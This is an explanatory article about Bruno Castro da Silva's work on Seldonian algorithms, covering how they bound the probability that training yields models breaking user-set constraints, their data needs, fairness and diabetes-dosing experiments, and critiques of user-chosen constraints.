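# Bruno Castro da Silva on guaranteeing machine learning behavior, and critiques of the Seldonian approach

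## Castro da Silva's work and how a Seldonian algorithm operates

Bruno Castro da Silva is a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards and penalties how to make a series of decisions. He and five co-authors introduced Seldonian algorithms in the *Science* paper *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas et al., 2019). A Seldonian algorithm lets its user define undesirable behavior and limits the probability that training will return a model that behaves that way. The name refers to Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

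Castro da Silva studied computer science at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS) in Brazil and received his doctorate from UMass Amherst in 2014. His supervisor was Andrew Barto, who later shared the Turing Award with Richard Sutton for laying the foundations of reinforcement learning. Castro da Silva then did a postdoc at MIT and went back to UFRGS as an associate professor. He returned to UMass Amherst as an assistant professor in 2021, according to the university's profile *Bruno Castro da Silva*. His homepage, *Bruno Castro da Silva*, lists him as an assistant professor and co-director of the Autonomous Learning Lab, which Barto founded. In June 2025, UMass Amherst's *Pioneering AI Research to Address Complex Challenges in Society* described him and Philip Thomas, the first author of the 2019 paper, as the lab's co-directors. Thomas's time as director ended in 2026, according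 to UMass Amherst's page *Philip Thomas*.

On his homepage, Castro da Silva names two problems that particularly interest him. One is how a learning program can break a complex task into simpler ones and acquire a reusable skill for each. The other, which Seldonian algorithms address, is how it can learn those skills "in a way that meets user-specified safety requirements with high probability."

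According to the contribution note at the end of the *Science* paper, Thomas conceived the idea with early guidance from Barto, and he and Emma Brunskill of Stanford developed the formal framework, which includes the definitions below. Castro da Silva, then at UFRGS, worked with Thomas on the regression experiments, which predicted students' grades. All six authors wrote and edited the text.

He also co-wrote the first public version, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), with Thomas and other colleagues. The paper starts from the premise that, in general, nobody can guarantee that a machine learning algorithm will never produce undesirable behavior, but a designer can set an upper limit on the probability that it will.

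### Constraining the algorithm instead of the solution

Most machine learning algorithms start from the same recipe, which Thomas and colleagues call the standard approach. Find a solution in

arg max f(θ), over all θ in Θ.

Here θ (theta) is a solution, which is whatever training returns, such as a predictor or a policy for choosing actions. Θ is the set of allowed solutions, and f is the objective, which scores how good each one is. "Arg max" picks out the θ with the highest score. In linear regression, θ is the slope and intercept of a line, and f is the negative of the mean squared error. The algorithm cannot compute the true f(θ), so it uses an estimate from data.

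A user who wants to rule out a behavior can remove the bad solutions from Θ or add a penalty to f, but both options are awkward. Removing solutions requires knowing which ones are bad, and that usually depends on a probability distribution the user doesn't have. If the user adds a penalty instead, they have to choose how heavily it should weigh against accuracy.

The paper's supplement has a synthetic example that shows why a user might need such a rule even for linear regression. An employer predicts applicants' aptitude from a single résumé score. The applicants come from two groups of equal size, A and B. On a scale from −3 to 3, aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and the résumé score is the applicant's true aptitude plus random noise. Given unlimited data, ordinary least squares predicts that an applicant's aptitude is two thirds of the score. On average, this underrates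 group A by a third of a point and overrates group B by the same amount, a gap of 0.67. The gap arises because minimizing squared error pulls predictions towards the overall average, which lies between the two groups' averages. This happens even though neither group is a minority, the data contain no bias against anyone, and the regression has no information about who belongs to which group.

The obvious fix is to require that θ be safe with probability at least 95%. Thomas and colleagues reject this as meaningless. A particular line either has a gap above the limit or it doesn't, so the probability is 0 or 1 and the user has no way of knowing which. What does vary is the data: a different sample of applicants would have produced a different line. So they put the requirement on the algorithm, in what they call a Seldonian optimization problem:

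arg max f(a), over all a in 𝒜, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

D is the whole training set and the only random input in the formula. (If an algorithm uses random numbers, the definition counts them as part of D.) An algorithm a is a function from data sets to solutions, so a(D) is the solution a returns when trained on D. 𝒜 is the set of algorithms the designer will consider. The objective f now scores algorithms. Each gᵢ is a user-chosen measure of one kind of undesirable behavior, scaled so that any value above zero is unacceptable. Each of the n behavioral constraints requires the corresponding gᵢ to be at or below zero. Each δᵢ (delta) is the highest probability the user will accept that training returns a solution that breaks constraint i.

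With δ = 0.05, the constraint means roughly that if the algorithm were run on a hundred training sets drawn from the same source, no more than about five of the resulting solutions would be expected to behave undesirably. The guarantee applies to the procedure across all the data sets it might have received.

δ is different from a probability inside g. In one of the supplement's examples, a neural network classifies tumors, and the user defines g so that it is at most zero only when the network misclassifies a malignant tumor as benign no more than 0.1% of the time. The 0.1% limit applies to the trained network's error rate, while δ is the maximum chance that training on an unlucky sample returns a network that exceeds that limit. Each δ covers only one constraint, so two constraints with δ set to 0.05 leave up to a 10% chance that at least one fails. A user who needs both to hold can combine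 them into a single g.

Finding the best algorithm under these constraints is generally intractable, and the definition doesn't require it. An algorithm is Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints while attempting to optimize f.

### From the data to a returned solution

Suppose the employer in the supplement's example has records of 4,000 past applicants, half from each group. The user also supplies a definition of undesirable behavior and a δ. Let d(θ) be the average prediction error in group A minus that in group B, and let the largest tolerable gap be 0.2. Then g(θ) = |d(θ)| − 0.2, and δ can be 0.05. The user doesn't have to know the gap for any particular line, and future applicants don't have to disclose their group.

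UMass Amherst's tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* describes how the algorithm splits the records into candidate data, D₁, and safety data, D₂. Candidate selection uses D₁ to pick one solution, the candidate. The safety test then uses D₂ to decide whether to return it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF).

The safety test is the easier part to explain first, because candidate selection depends on it. Say the split is even, which leaves 1,000 applicants from each group in D₂. The test can pair them off, one from A with one from B, and take the difference between their prediction errors. The average of those 1,000 differences is an estimate of the gap. An estimate can be lucky, so the test adds a margin:

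upper bound = sample mean + t × (sample standard deviation / √m).

Here m is the number of differences, and t is a cut-off from Student's t-distribution that depends on m and δ. Because the gap could run in either direction, the test applies the formula to both, allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each, which makes t about 1.96. For lines with a small gap in this population, the differences have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the margin is 0.09. If the candidate line's gap on the held-out records is 0.05, the upper bound on the gap is 0.14. That is under the limit of 0.2, so the upper bound on g is below zero and the employer gets the line. If the held-out gap is 0.13, the upper bound is 0.22 and the employer gets NSF, even though 0.13 is within the limit.

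In candidate selection, the algorithm looks for the most accurate line among those it predicts will pass the safety test. The line with the smallest squared error on D₁ would be close to the two-thirds line and would fail the test almost every time. To predict whether a line will pass, the algorithm applies the safety test's formula to the candidate data, but plugs in the size of the safety data. This kind of search tends to overfit D₁ and make the predictions overconfident, so the UMass Amherst tutorial doubles the margin at this stage, a step it labels a hack. In the employer's case, the result is a line with a slope just under 1. The limit raises the mean squared error to about 0.97, from 0.67 for the unconstrained line.

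The records are split because the bound in the safety test is valid only for a solution chosen without looking at the test data, even though both steps would work better with all 4,000. If an algorithm searches thousands of lines for one that looks safe on a given sample, its choice will depend partly on chance features of that sample. According to the supplement, if an algorithm may return any solution that looks safe at confidence 1 − δ on the data it searched, the probability of returning an unsafe one can be as large as δ times the number of solutions in Θ, up to a maximum of 1. At δ = 0.05, twenty solutions are enough to reach that maximum, and there are infinitely many lines.

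Held-out data solves this because the safety test examines only one solution, and D₂ was not used to choose it. As UMass Amherst points out, the guarantee then holds whatever method picked the candidate. A bad method only leads to more NSFs. But the stated δ no longer applies if a user gets NSF, adjusts something and tries again on the same safety data, because the user is then selecting on D₂.

NSF means that the held-out evidence for this candidate was too weak, not that no acceptable solution exists. With 250 pairs instead of 1,000, the margin doubles, and even the line with a gap of 0.05 fails. For the purposes of the guarantee, NSF has to count as satisfying the constraint, so an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns NSF is Seldonian, even though it is useless.

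δ limits how often training returns a solution that violates the constraint, as a share of all training runs, including those that end in No Solution Found (NSF). If an algorithm with δ = 0.05 returns NSF for 90 of every 100 data sets, the guarantee still allows five of the other ten solutions to violate the constraint. So 1 − δ is not the probability that a returned model is safe.

UMass Amherst warns against calling this procedure "the" Seldonian algorithm, since any algorithm that meets the definition qualifies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) still uses the same data split, candidate selection and safety test. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which uses a different method to keep risk within user-set limits, points out that a Seldonian algorithm certifies the solutions it returns itself but cannot regulate a model that another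 algorithm has already trained.

### Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms

The employer's algorithm isn't strictly Seldonian. The t-based bound assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent values usually follows a normal distribution approximately, but not exactly. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian when it relies on reasonable but false assumptions like this one.

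A designer who wants the strict version can replace the t-based bound with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution whose values have known limits. However, if aptitudes and predictions both stay between −3 and 3, Hoeffding's inequality gives the employer a margin of about 1.03 on the same 1,000 pairs, roughly twelve times the t-based margin. With a tolerable gap of 0.2, no line could pass, even one with no gap.

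Designers accept quasi-Seldonian algorithms because a strict guarantee has to cover every distribution, even ones nothing like the user's, and for some problems this would require an impractical amount of data before the algorithm could return a solution. The supplement adds that scientists routinely rely on the same approximations, such as Student's t-test, in high-risk medical research. This seems a fair defense of common practice, but it doesn't show that the approximation is good for any particular user's data, and the user may not know that the algorithm makes one.

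The supplement concedes that last point. According to it, designers should state their false assumptions openly. They should also not call a quasi-Seldonian algorithm Seldonian by declaring that it applies only where the assumptions hold, when people will probably use it where they don't. The group's tutorial is less strict and calls its t-based algorithm Seldonian throughout. Both algorithms shown in the grade-prediction experiment that Castro da Silva worked on were quasi-Seldonian, so the paper gives their confidence level as "approximately" 95%.

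## His case for guarantees and for constraints set by users

Castro da Silva has written little about guarantees in his own name. On his homepage, he says he wants people to be able to use reinforcement learning widely in homes and workplaces, safely and "with as little human intervention as possible." His UMass Amherst directory entry repeats the homepage's phrase "user-specified safety requirements" but also describes learning that is safe "according to criteria defined by a designer." In the Seldonian framework, the designer builds the algorithm and the user sets the criteria, so the two phrases would conflict if "designer" had its technical meaning in the entry, but it probably doesn't.

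Castro da Silva seems not to have argued this case at length in any talk or interview, so the full argument has to be found in the papers he co-wrote. The Los Angeles Times (*Even computer algorithms can be biased*, 2019), Stanford News and the Spanish science agency SINC (*Nuevos algoritmos vigilan el buen comportamiento de la inteligencia artificial*, 2019) all covered the *Science* paper, but they quoted Thomas and Brunskill, not him. Thomas, who runs the group's website, warns there that the views are his own and that his co-authors may not share them.

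### The argument he signed

*Seldonian Toolkit* (2023), which Castro da Silva co-wrote with Hoag, Kostas and others, argues from harm that learning systems have already done. It cites IBM's Watson, which recommended potentially fatal cancer treatments, and crime-prediction software in 11 US states, in which ProPublica found racial bias. The paper attributes such harm to a disconnect between users and developers. Doctors, lawyers and hiring managers know what counts as unsafe or unfair in their work, but the engineers who build their software usually don't, and usually aren't machine learning experts either.

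Standard algorithms give these users no good way to act on what they know. In their supplement, Thomas and colleagues imagine someone who wants to ensure that a robot controlled by a neural network never harms a human. The user can't tell which settings of the network's weights to exclude, and penalizing harm in the objective doesn't rule it out. Most reinforcement learning algorithms aren't guaranteed to find the best solution from limited data, and the worse one they find may be dangerous. The co-authors' intended users include machine learning researchers, but also businesspeople fitting a line in Excel and children programming Lego robots.

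Such users can recognize a bad outcome. A doctor knows that a blood sugar reading is dangerous without knowing how often a given dosing policy would cause it. So the co-authors ask the user only to identify bad outcomes. In their regression algorithm, the user supplies a formula that the algorithm can compute from the records, and g is the formula's expected value. In their reinforcement learning algorithm, the user can score each past sequence of decisions −1 if something bad happened and 0 if it didn't.

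The designer must do the remaining work of building an algorithm that accepts many possible definitions of g and enforces the one the user picks. Thomas told the Los Angeles Times that this makes the algorithm somewhat more complicated but much easier to use responsibly. It also lets a specialist work out the hard statistics once, so that a hospital or a bank doesn't have to do so every time it trains a model.

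The co-authors argue that users also need a guarantee because a model can look fair on its training data and turn out unfair on new people. They also hope that guarantees will open up applications for which people had considered machine learning too risky. *Conformal Policy Control*, by a different group, makes part of the same case, that users who can state directly how much risk they will tolerate no longer have to tune settings by trial and error. But its guarantee limits the average loss, which can be low even when a few outcomes are very bad. The Seldonian approach limits the chance that a solution violates a constraint, but not how large the violation can be.

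Thomas, again speaking for himself, said in UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees* that users should be able to select the definition of fairness that suits their application, rather than have the designer choose one for everybody. He noted that a recent paper had listed 21 definitions. Some fairness requirements can't all hold at once, so somebody has to choose between them, but it doesn't follow that the user is the right person to do it.

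### Evidence from Brazilian students' grades

Castro da Silva worked on the experiment that most directly supports the argument. Thomas and colleagues used the records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict each student's grade point average over the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exam scores. They defined undesirable behavior as a large gap between the average prediction errors for men and for women.

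They ran three standard methods: linear regression, a neural network and a random forest. All three tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Los Angeles Times put the average gap at 0.3 grade points, enough to greatly affect a student's chances of admission. Two versions of the group's algorithm held the gap to within 0.05, with about 95% probability.

Ordinary methods did treat women worse on real data, and a user could limit this by specifying the gap. The constraint is narrow, though. It allows large errors for individual students as long as the averages for men and women match, and it treats the recorded grades as accurate. If professors had graded women too harshly, an algorithm that satisfied the constraint would carry that bias into its predictions. In the supplement, the co-authors say that a very similar measure doesn't capture every type of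 discrimination.

A second experiment, which two of the other co-authors led, used the same students to test whether the approach works with other definitions. The task was now to predict whether a student's average would be above 3.0, and the group tried five popular definitions of fairness:

- Demographic parity: the classifier predicts success for about the same share of men and women.
- Disparate impact: the same comparison, expressed as a ratio of the two shares.
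- Equal opportunity: among students who do get above 3.0, the classifier misses about the same share of each gender.
- Predictive equality: among students who don't, it wrongly predicts success for about the same share of each.
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity and predictive equality together.

The group ran 250 trials with δ set to 0.05 and compared its algorithms with two established methods for fair classification, Fairness Constraints and Microsoft's Fairlearn, each at several settings. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian algorithms needed what the co-authors call a reasonable amount of data and lost little accuracy.

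This is stronger evidence for the guarantee than the first experiment, because δ refers to failures over repeated training and here the group counted failures over many runs. The comparison favors the Seldonian algorithms in one respect, because they can return No Solution Found, which never counts as a violation, while the other methods always return a classifier, however little data they have. A user could also run the same safety test on a Fairlearn classifier, using held-out data. The guarantee would be just as good, although the classifier might fail the test more often. The results therefore support held-out testing more than they support the rest of the algorithm.

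### Whether users can choose the right constraint

Leo Anthony Celi, an intensive care doctor at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and a research scientist at MIT, doubted the division of labor. He had helped develop an AI program to improve sepsis treatment. He told the Los Angeles Times that machine learning experts have to stay involved throughout to notice when an algorithm is behaving badly and fix it. He also wanted doctors, nurses and pharmacists to be more active in developing the algorithms they rely on.

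Giving clinicians a bigger role fits the Seldonian approach well, but keeping experts involved is harder to reconcile with it. The safety test checks only the constraint g that the user supplied. If a dosing policy keeps blood sugar within the limit but harms patients in some other way, it passes, even though an expert watching the results might have caught the problem. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework neither gives machines human-like values nor prevents behavior the user never considered. A hospital can use a Seldonian algorithm and employ an expert too, but then it relies on the expert to catch the harms that nobody thought to specify. The promise that doctors can safely use these algorithms without an expert therefore looks too strong.

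The Seldonian Toolkit is the group's main attempt to make the user's part easier. It has a library that trains models, another that compares them with standard ones, and a browser interface in which users build constraints by dragging blocks together. Suppose a bank wants demographic parity in its loans. The user can pick it from five ready-made fairness definitions or assemble it:

abs((PR | [Male]) − (PR | [Female])) − 0.15 ≤ 0

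PR is the positive rate, here the share of applicants who get a loan. Under the formula, the shares for men and women may differ by at most 15 percentage points. The user also sets δ.

This is much easier than writing a statistical test, but the user still has to make the difficult decision of where to set the threshold, which here is 0.15. A bank that lends to 45% of men and 30% of women satisfies the constraint, and many people would call that unfair. Some harms don't fit into a formula like this. Hoag and colleagues mention a chess robot that broke a child's finger, and accept that ordinary users would struggle to describe that mathematically. They say the toolkit should let users rule it out anyway, but they don't show how.

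The library for comparisons at least lets a user see how a constraint affects accuracy and how much data it requires. In a made-up example with house prices, the constraint was that predictions should be about equally accurate in two zip codes. Ordinary linear regression violated it every time and the Seldonian model never did. But the Seldonian model was less accurate, and the toolkit returned no model until it had about 1,000 data points. Hoag and colleagues stress that they picked the example to show the trade-offs and that the loss of accuracy is often small. Their early testers were six groups of computer science graduate students, not the doctors and hiring managers the interface is meant for.

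In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) used two online surveys of the public to test how well people without technical training understand definitions like these. They presented each definition as a rule that a manager has to follow, for example when hiring, and tested whether people could apply it. In the first survey, 147 people answered nine questions about demographic parity, which the researchers considered the simplest definition, and scored 6.2 on average. Participants who admitted to using their own idea of fairness instead of the rule averaged 4.9, compared with 7.1 for those who said they had used only the rule.

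The second survey, of 349 people, also covered equal opportunity and equalized odds. More educated participants understood the rules better, and the hardest rule was equal opportunity in terms of missed candidates, the version in the list above. People who understood a rule poorly also tended to view it less negatively. This is a problem for the case for user control, because it suggests that a user who has picked the wrong constraint may be happy with it. However, Saha and colleagues surveyed the general public, and a loan officer may understand rules about loans better.

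*Towards Responsible AI* (2022) describes a study in which loan officers and data scientists tried out an interface for examining fairness. Both groups, especially the data scientists, wanted to know more about how the fairness measures worked and which ones to select. Even so, seven data scientists and four loan officers said they would use a tool for building custom measures. The loan officers wanted a measure based on whether an applicant could afford the loan, regardless of gender or other sensitive attributes. The co-authors expect this kind of knowledge from domain experts, although the study's researchers point out that somebody then has to define affordability fairly.

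Experts may also want a kind of fairness that the toolkit doesn't make easy to specify. According to *EARN Fairness* (2024), data scientists working on loans tend to prefer measures that compare groups, while domain experts mostly care about individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly. The toolkit's ready-made blocks are rates for groups. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), people judge pairs of individuals instead of writing formulas, and the algorithm then looks for an accurate model that rarely violates those judgments. A Seldonian algorithm could in principle use the violation rate as its g, so the user wouldn't have to see an equation.

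### Constraining what happens later

A user's measure can be clear and enforceable and still miss the harm. The Los Angeles Times described a program for selecting patients for extra care that enrolled too few Black patients, largely because it relied on past health spending, which was lower for them. The program might have passed a user's requirement that it predict spending equally accurately for Black and white patients.

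Castro da Silva and his student Aline Weber have worked on a partial answer, which is to constrain the eventual outcome itself. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, start from an earlier finding that a classifier can satisfy a standard fairness definition and still leave the group it was supposed to protect worse off. Their algorithm, ELF, lets a bank require that applicants in a disadvantaged group do at least as well two years after the decision as they did under the bank's old classifier. If the measure is their savings rate, then

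g(θ) = τ − E[savings rate under the new classifier | disadvantaged group],

where τ (tau) is the group's average savings rate under the old classifier.

The bank has only seen what happened under the old classifier, so ELF reweights the old records, a technique called importance sampling. It multiplies each outcome by the probability that the new classifier would make the recorded prediction, divided by the probability that the old one would. Suppose the old classifier predicted repayment for a certain type of applicant half the time, and the new one would do so 80% of the time. Applicants who got a loan later saved 10% of their income, and those who didn't saved 5%. The first group's outcomes get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so they count as 16%. The second group's outcomes get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so they count as 2%. Half the records are of each kind, so the average is 9%, which is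 what the new classifier would produce (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5%). ELF then runs the usual safety test on the reweighted records.

Weber and colleagues prove that ELF is Seldonian and that, under mild assumptions and with enough data, it will find a fair classifier if one exists. ELF reduced long-term unfairness in their experiments. The reweighting works only if the old classifier sometimes made the predictions that the new one would make. For example, a bank that always turned down a certain type of applicant has no record of how loans would have affected those applicants. The bank also has to wait two years for the data and hope that conditions don't change.

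With ELF, users no longer have to guess which property of today's predictions will lead to good results later, but they still have to decide which result matters, for whom and after how long. For example, a bank that tracks only its borrowers' savings won't notice if its loans make them ill with worry.

### Who the user is

All of this assumes that the user means well. Weber and colleagues, Castro da Silva among them, note that an adversary could use their method to enforce bias instead of reducing it. Even an honest user is usually the bank or the employer, while the applicants have the most to lose. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* cites a view common among philosophers that the best judges of whether a decision is fair are the people it affects and the experts who understand its context. Castro da Silva's co-authors have made a good case for consulting the experts. Their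 framework allows a bank to ask its applicants which constraint they would choose but doesn't require it to, and the guarantee is valid either way.

Some critics would object to certain uses of AI before anyone chose a constraint. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019), published three weeks after the *Science* paper, described a split between researchers who wanted to fix biased systems with better mathematics and others who thought that AI had no place in some decisions. Abeba Birhane, then at University College Dublin, argued that developers should first ask of a tool, "is it even necessary in the first place?" Arvind Narayanan of Princeton dismissed systems that are supposed to predict social outcomes such as job performance as "AI snake oil." Neither was talking about Seldonian algorithms, but the supplement's main example is an employer who predicts applicants' aptitude from their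 résumés. A constraint can make that employer's errors more even across groups. If the predictions are poor to begin with, they will be about equally poor for everyone, even though the employer has a guarantee.

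## What the guarantee assumes and how much data it needs

Suppose a hospital's doctors agree that a new dosing policy should harm patients in at most 0.1% of cases, and a Seldonian algorithm given this constraint and δ = 0.05 returns a policy. The 0.1% is an average over cases, so the policy may harm some smaller group of patients much more often. The 95% confidence level (1 − δ) applies to the algorithm over repeated training sets, not to this particular policy.

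### What δ limits

Because runs that end in No Solution Found (NSF) count as safe, more than 5% of the policies the hospital receives can be unsafe. The unsafe share can be as high as δ divided by the probability that the algorithm returns a policy. For example, if candidate selection always proposes a policy slightly over the limit, that policy passes the safety test at most 5% of the time, so the guarantee holds, but every policy the hospital receives is unsafe. The risk is greatest when data are scarce or the constraint is nearly impossible to meet, since both make NSF common.

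In most of these failures, though, the policy should exceed the allowed rate of harm only slightly. Suppose the test requires no harm in 3,000 held-out cases. A policy that harms just over 0.1% of patients passes about 5% of the time, but one that harms 0.2% passes only about 0.25% of the time.

Retrying on the same held-out data is more dangerous because, with ten candidates, the chance of ending up with an unsafe policy can reach 50%. According to the group's tutorial page *Advanced Topics*, the next safety test after an NSF must use entirely new data, and how to reuse old data intelligently is an open problem. The hospital could also fix the number of candidates in advance and divide δ among them. With Hoeffding's inequality, dividing δ = 0.05 equally among ten candidates gives each 0.005 and requires about 77% more data than testing one candidate at 0.05.

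New data restore the guarantee for each run, but unsafe policies can still accumulate over many runs. If the hospital retrains its policy every month for five years with δ = 0.05, the guarantee allows an average of three unsafe policies.

### How many records it takes

For outcomes between 0 and 1, such as harm (1) or no harm (0), Hoeffding's inequality adds this margin to the sample mean:

margin = √(ln(1/δ) / 2m),

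where m is the number of held-out records. With δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.05 takes about 600 records and a margin of 0.01 about 15,000. To shrink the margin by a factor of ten, the hospital needs a hundred times as many records.

The 600 records are only those used in the safety test. The regression algorithms of Thomas and colleagues set aside 80% of the data for this test, so with that split the hospital would need 750 records in all. If the constraint concerns a group that makes up 2% of patients, the hospital needs 600 held-out records from that group, which requires 30,000 held-out records overall.

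Rare harms require much more data. Showing with Hoeffding's inequality that a policy harms fewer than 0.1% of patients takes about 1.5 million held-out records, even if none contains a harm. Most of that requirement comes from Hoeffding's inequality, not the Seldonian framework, which lets the designer use any valid bound. Thomas and colleagues suggest the empirical Bernstein bound, which is tighter when outcomes vary little. For yes-or-no outcomes, a designer can also use the exact binomial bound, which uses the probability of seeing only harmless cases if the true rate of harm were 0.1%. That probability falls just under 0.05 at 2,995 cases, so about 3,000 harmless cases are enough.

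| Bound | Held-out records needed to certify a harm rate below 0.1%, with no harm observed | Assumption, besides independent records |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | about 1,500,000 | Outcomes lie between known limits |
| Empirical Bernstein | about 8,600 | Outcomes lie between known limits |
| Exact binomial | about 3,000 | Outcomes are yes or no |
| Student's t | 2 | The sample mean is normally distributed |

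The absurd result in the last row shows when not to use a quasi-Seldonian algorithm. The t-test's margin is proportional to the sample standard deviation, which is zero if no harm has occurred, so the policy passes. A policy that harms 1% of patients, ten times the limit, has a 37% chance of harming no one in 100 cases and therefore passing the test, although δ is 5%.

The t-test is a reasonable trade-off for common outcomes. If a policy has a bad result in about half of cases, a margin of 0.05 requires about 270 records instead of 600. But the harms that people most want to rule out are often rare and severe, and the normal approximation is least accurate for those.

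Even 3,000 held-out cases are enough only if none involves harm. One harm raises the requirement to about 4,700. A policy that harms 0.05% of patients, half the limit, needs about 12,000 held-out cases for a 60% chance of passing. A large hospital might have that many records for a common treatment, but few hospitals would have that many for a rare disease.

### The diabetes experiment

Thomas and Brunskill led an experiment with colleagues to test how much data a reinforcement learning version of the Seldonian approach needs. The task was to adjust the insulin that a person with type 1 diabetes injects before meals. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over years, and too much can make it dangerously low within hours.

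The patient was a simulated adult in software that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The dose depended on the size of the meal, the current blood sugar and two personal settings. The experiment assumed that a doctor had given a plausible range for each setting, and the patient used a random pair of values from those ranges each day. Using the records from those days, the algorithm could pick one of 27 narrower pairs of ranges or return NSF, which kept the doctor's ranges in place.

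The constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more prevalent than under the doctor's ranges, with δ = 0.05. This standard is relative, so if the doctor's ranges are bad, an equally bad policy can still satisfy it. *Advanced Topics* shows how a user can set a fixed limit instead. The baseline was nearly the same algorithm without the constraint, but its objective also penalized low blood sugar.

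In the group's 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes found an improvement after one month of data and always did after about five months. It never made low blood sugar more prevalent, whereas the baseline often did when data were limited. Seeing no failures in 200 trials is good evidence that the true failure rate for this simulated patient was below about 1.5%, well under δ.

By about 75 days, the baseline was also safe at least 95% of the time, around when the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return solutions frequently. Thomas and colleagues take this to mean that the guarantee required little extra data. It also means that the guarantee mattered mostly in the first ten weeks, when it kept the doctor's ranges in place. That is still useful, because a doctor using the baseline would have no way of knowing when it had become safe.

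High blood sugar became more common because no constraint covered it. When the group constrained high blood sugar instead, each of the 27 options either broke the constraint or made the overall result worse. The algorithm returned "No Solution Found" (NSF) in all 32 trials.

The choice of measure also affected how much data the algorithm needed. The original measure penalized every minute below the target of 108 mg/dL, in proportion to the square of the shortfall, so most days contributed some information. When the group counted only the minutes at or below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low blood sugar, the algorithm needed more data. A user can therefore reduce the amount of data needed by measuring a common warning sign instead of the rare harm, provided the two are correlated.

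The group got similar results with ten simulated adults, though it ran only 32 trials for each adult and constraint. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of principle and don't recommend the algorithm for clinical use. A real patient's metabolism might also change over five months, which would make the early records a poor guide.

### Why sequences of decisions need more data

An algorithm can use importance sampling, as ELF does for loans, to estimate how a new policy would have affected past patients. This works well when each record contains one decision. When a record contains a sequence of decisions, its weight is the product of the ratios for every step, which can become enormous.

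Suppose the old policy chose between two drugs at random and the new policy would choose drug A 90% of the time. Each A in a record multiplies the record's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each B multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. After ten decisions, a record with ten As has a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, while most records have weights near zero. The weighted average is still right over many data sets, but in any one data set it depends on a few heavily weighted patients. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 such records give an estimate about as precise as seven records from the new policy itself would. Because weighted outcomes can range from 0 to 357, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 76 million records for a margin of 0.05, instead of 600.

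The diabetes experiment avoided this by design. The patient's settings stayed the same all day, so each day needed only one ratio. Every option covered a quarter of the doctor's range, and with the group's modified estimator, the reweighting amounts to averaging the days on which the settings fell inside that quarter. A hundred days of data gave each option about 25 days. The group also reduced the noise with predictions from an imperfect model of the patient. Because there were only 27 options, the algorithm could test all of them on the same data, without a data split, and divide δ by 28. The experiment therefore shows little about how much data a neural network would need to make hundreds of dosing decisions.

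*Conformal Policy Control* reduces the variance by capping the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the old one's. The cap limits how far the new policy can depart from the old one, which has to be safe to begin with. The group's Seldonian ML software page, *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, describes importance sampling as high-variance and points to later work that uses a model of the environment instead, though those estimates are only as accurate as the model.

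### Records from somewhere else

A Seldonian algorithm's guarantee doesn't require knowing the distribution of the data, but the data must come from the same conditions in which people will use the solution. The records must also be independent. If 3,000 records consist of 30 days from each of 100 patients, and the outcomes for a given patient have a correlation of 0.1, the records provide only about as much information as 770 independent ones. Treating each patient as one record solves this but leaves only 100 records.

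Distribution shift is harder to deal with. Suppose a policy harms 0.05% of patients under 65 and 0.2% of older ones. In a hospital where a fifth of patients are older, the overall rate is 0.08%, which is within the limit. In a hospital where half are older, the rate is 0.125%, and the policy breaks the constraint even though it treats patients the same way in both hospitals.

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022), which Castro da Silva co-wrote with Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, offers a partial solution. Its Shifty algorithms handle changes in the mix of groups. If the user knows the new mix, the algorithm can reweight the records to match it. If the user knows only that older patients will make up 20% to 50% of all patients, it can test the candidate against the worst mix in that range. In the example, it would use 50% and probably return NSF.

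Stephen Giguere had developed the method in his doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (2021). His experiments used the same kind of student data as the fairness experiments in the *Science* paper. The algorithms had to treat men and women fairly even if the racial mix of students changed after training. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms lost their guarantee when the mix changed, while the new ones kept it for all five fairness definitions. In at least some tests, the new algorithms were less accurate and needed more data.

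The 2022 paper claims that Shifty loses no accuracy if it has enough data. In *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Buchner, Schutte and colleagues reran the experiments with the original code. Their results supported the fairness guarantee, but they couldn't verify the accuracy claim.

Shifty assumes that only the mix of groups changes, and that the user can say by how much. If older patients at the new hospital are also sicker, the rates within each group change and the guarantee no longer holds. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines a related case, in which the share of positive outcomes changes within each group but people with a given outcome look the same as before. For example, more women might now repay their loans, while those who repay still resemble those who repaid in the past. Equalized odds and equal opportunity still hold because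 they compare people with the same outcome, but demographic parity can change substantially. A bank that expects repayment rates to change might therefore prefer equalized odds, though it may have better reasons than this statistical one for choosing a fairness definition.

Giguere also developed algorithms for users who don't know what will change. The user must set a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the algorithms allow for any shift within that limit. In his tests, they kept their guarantees but were again less accurate and needed more data.

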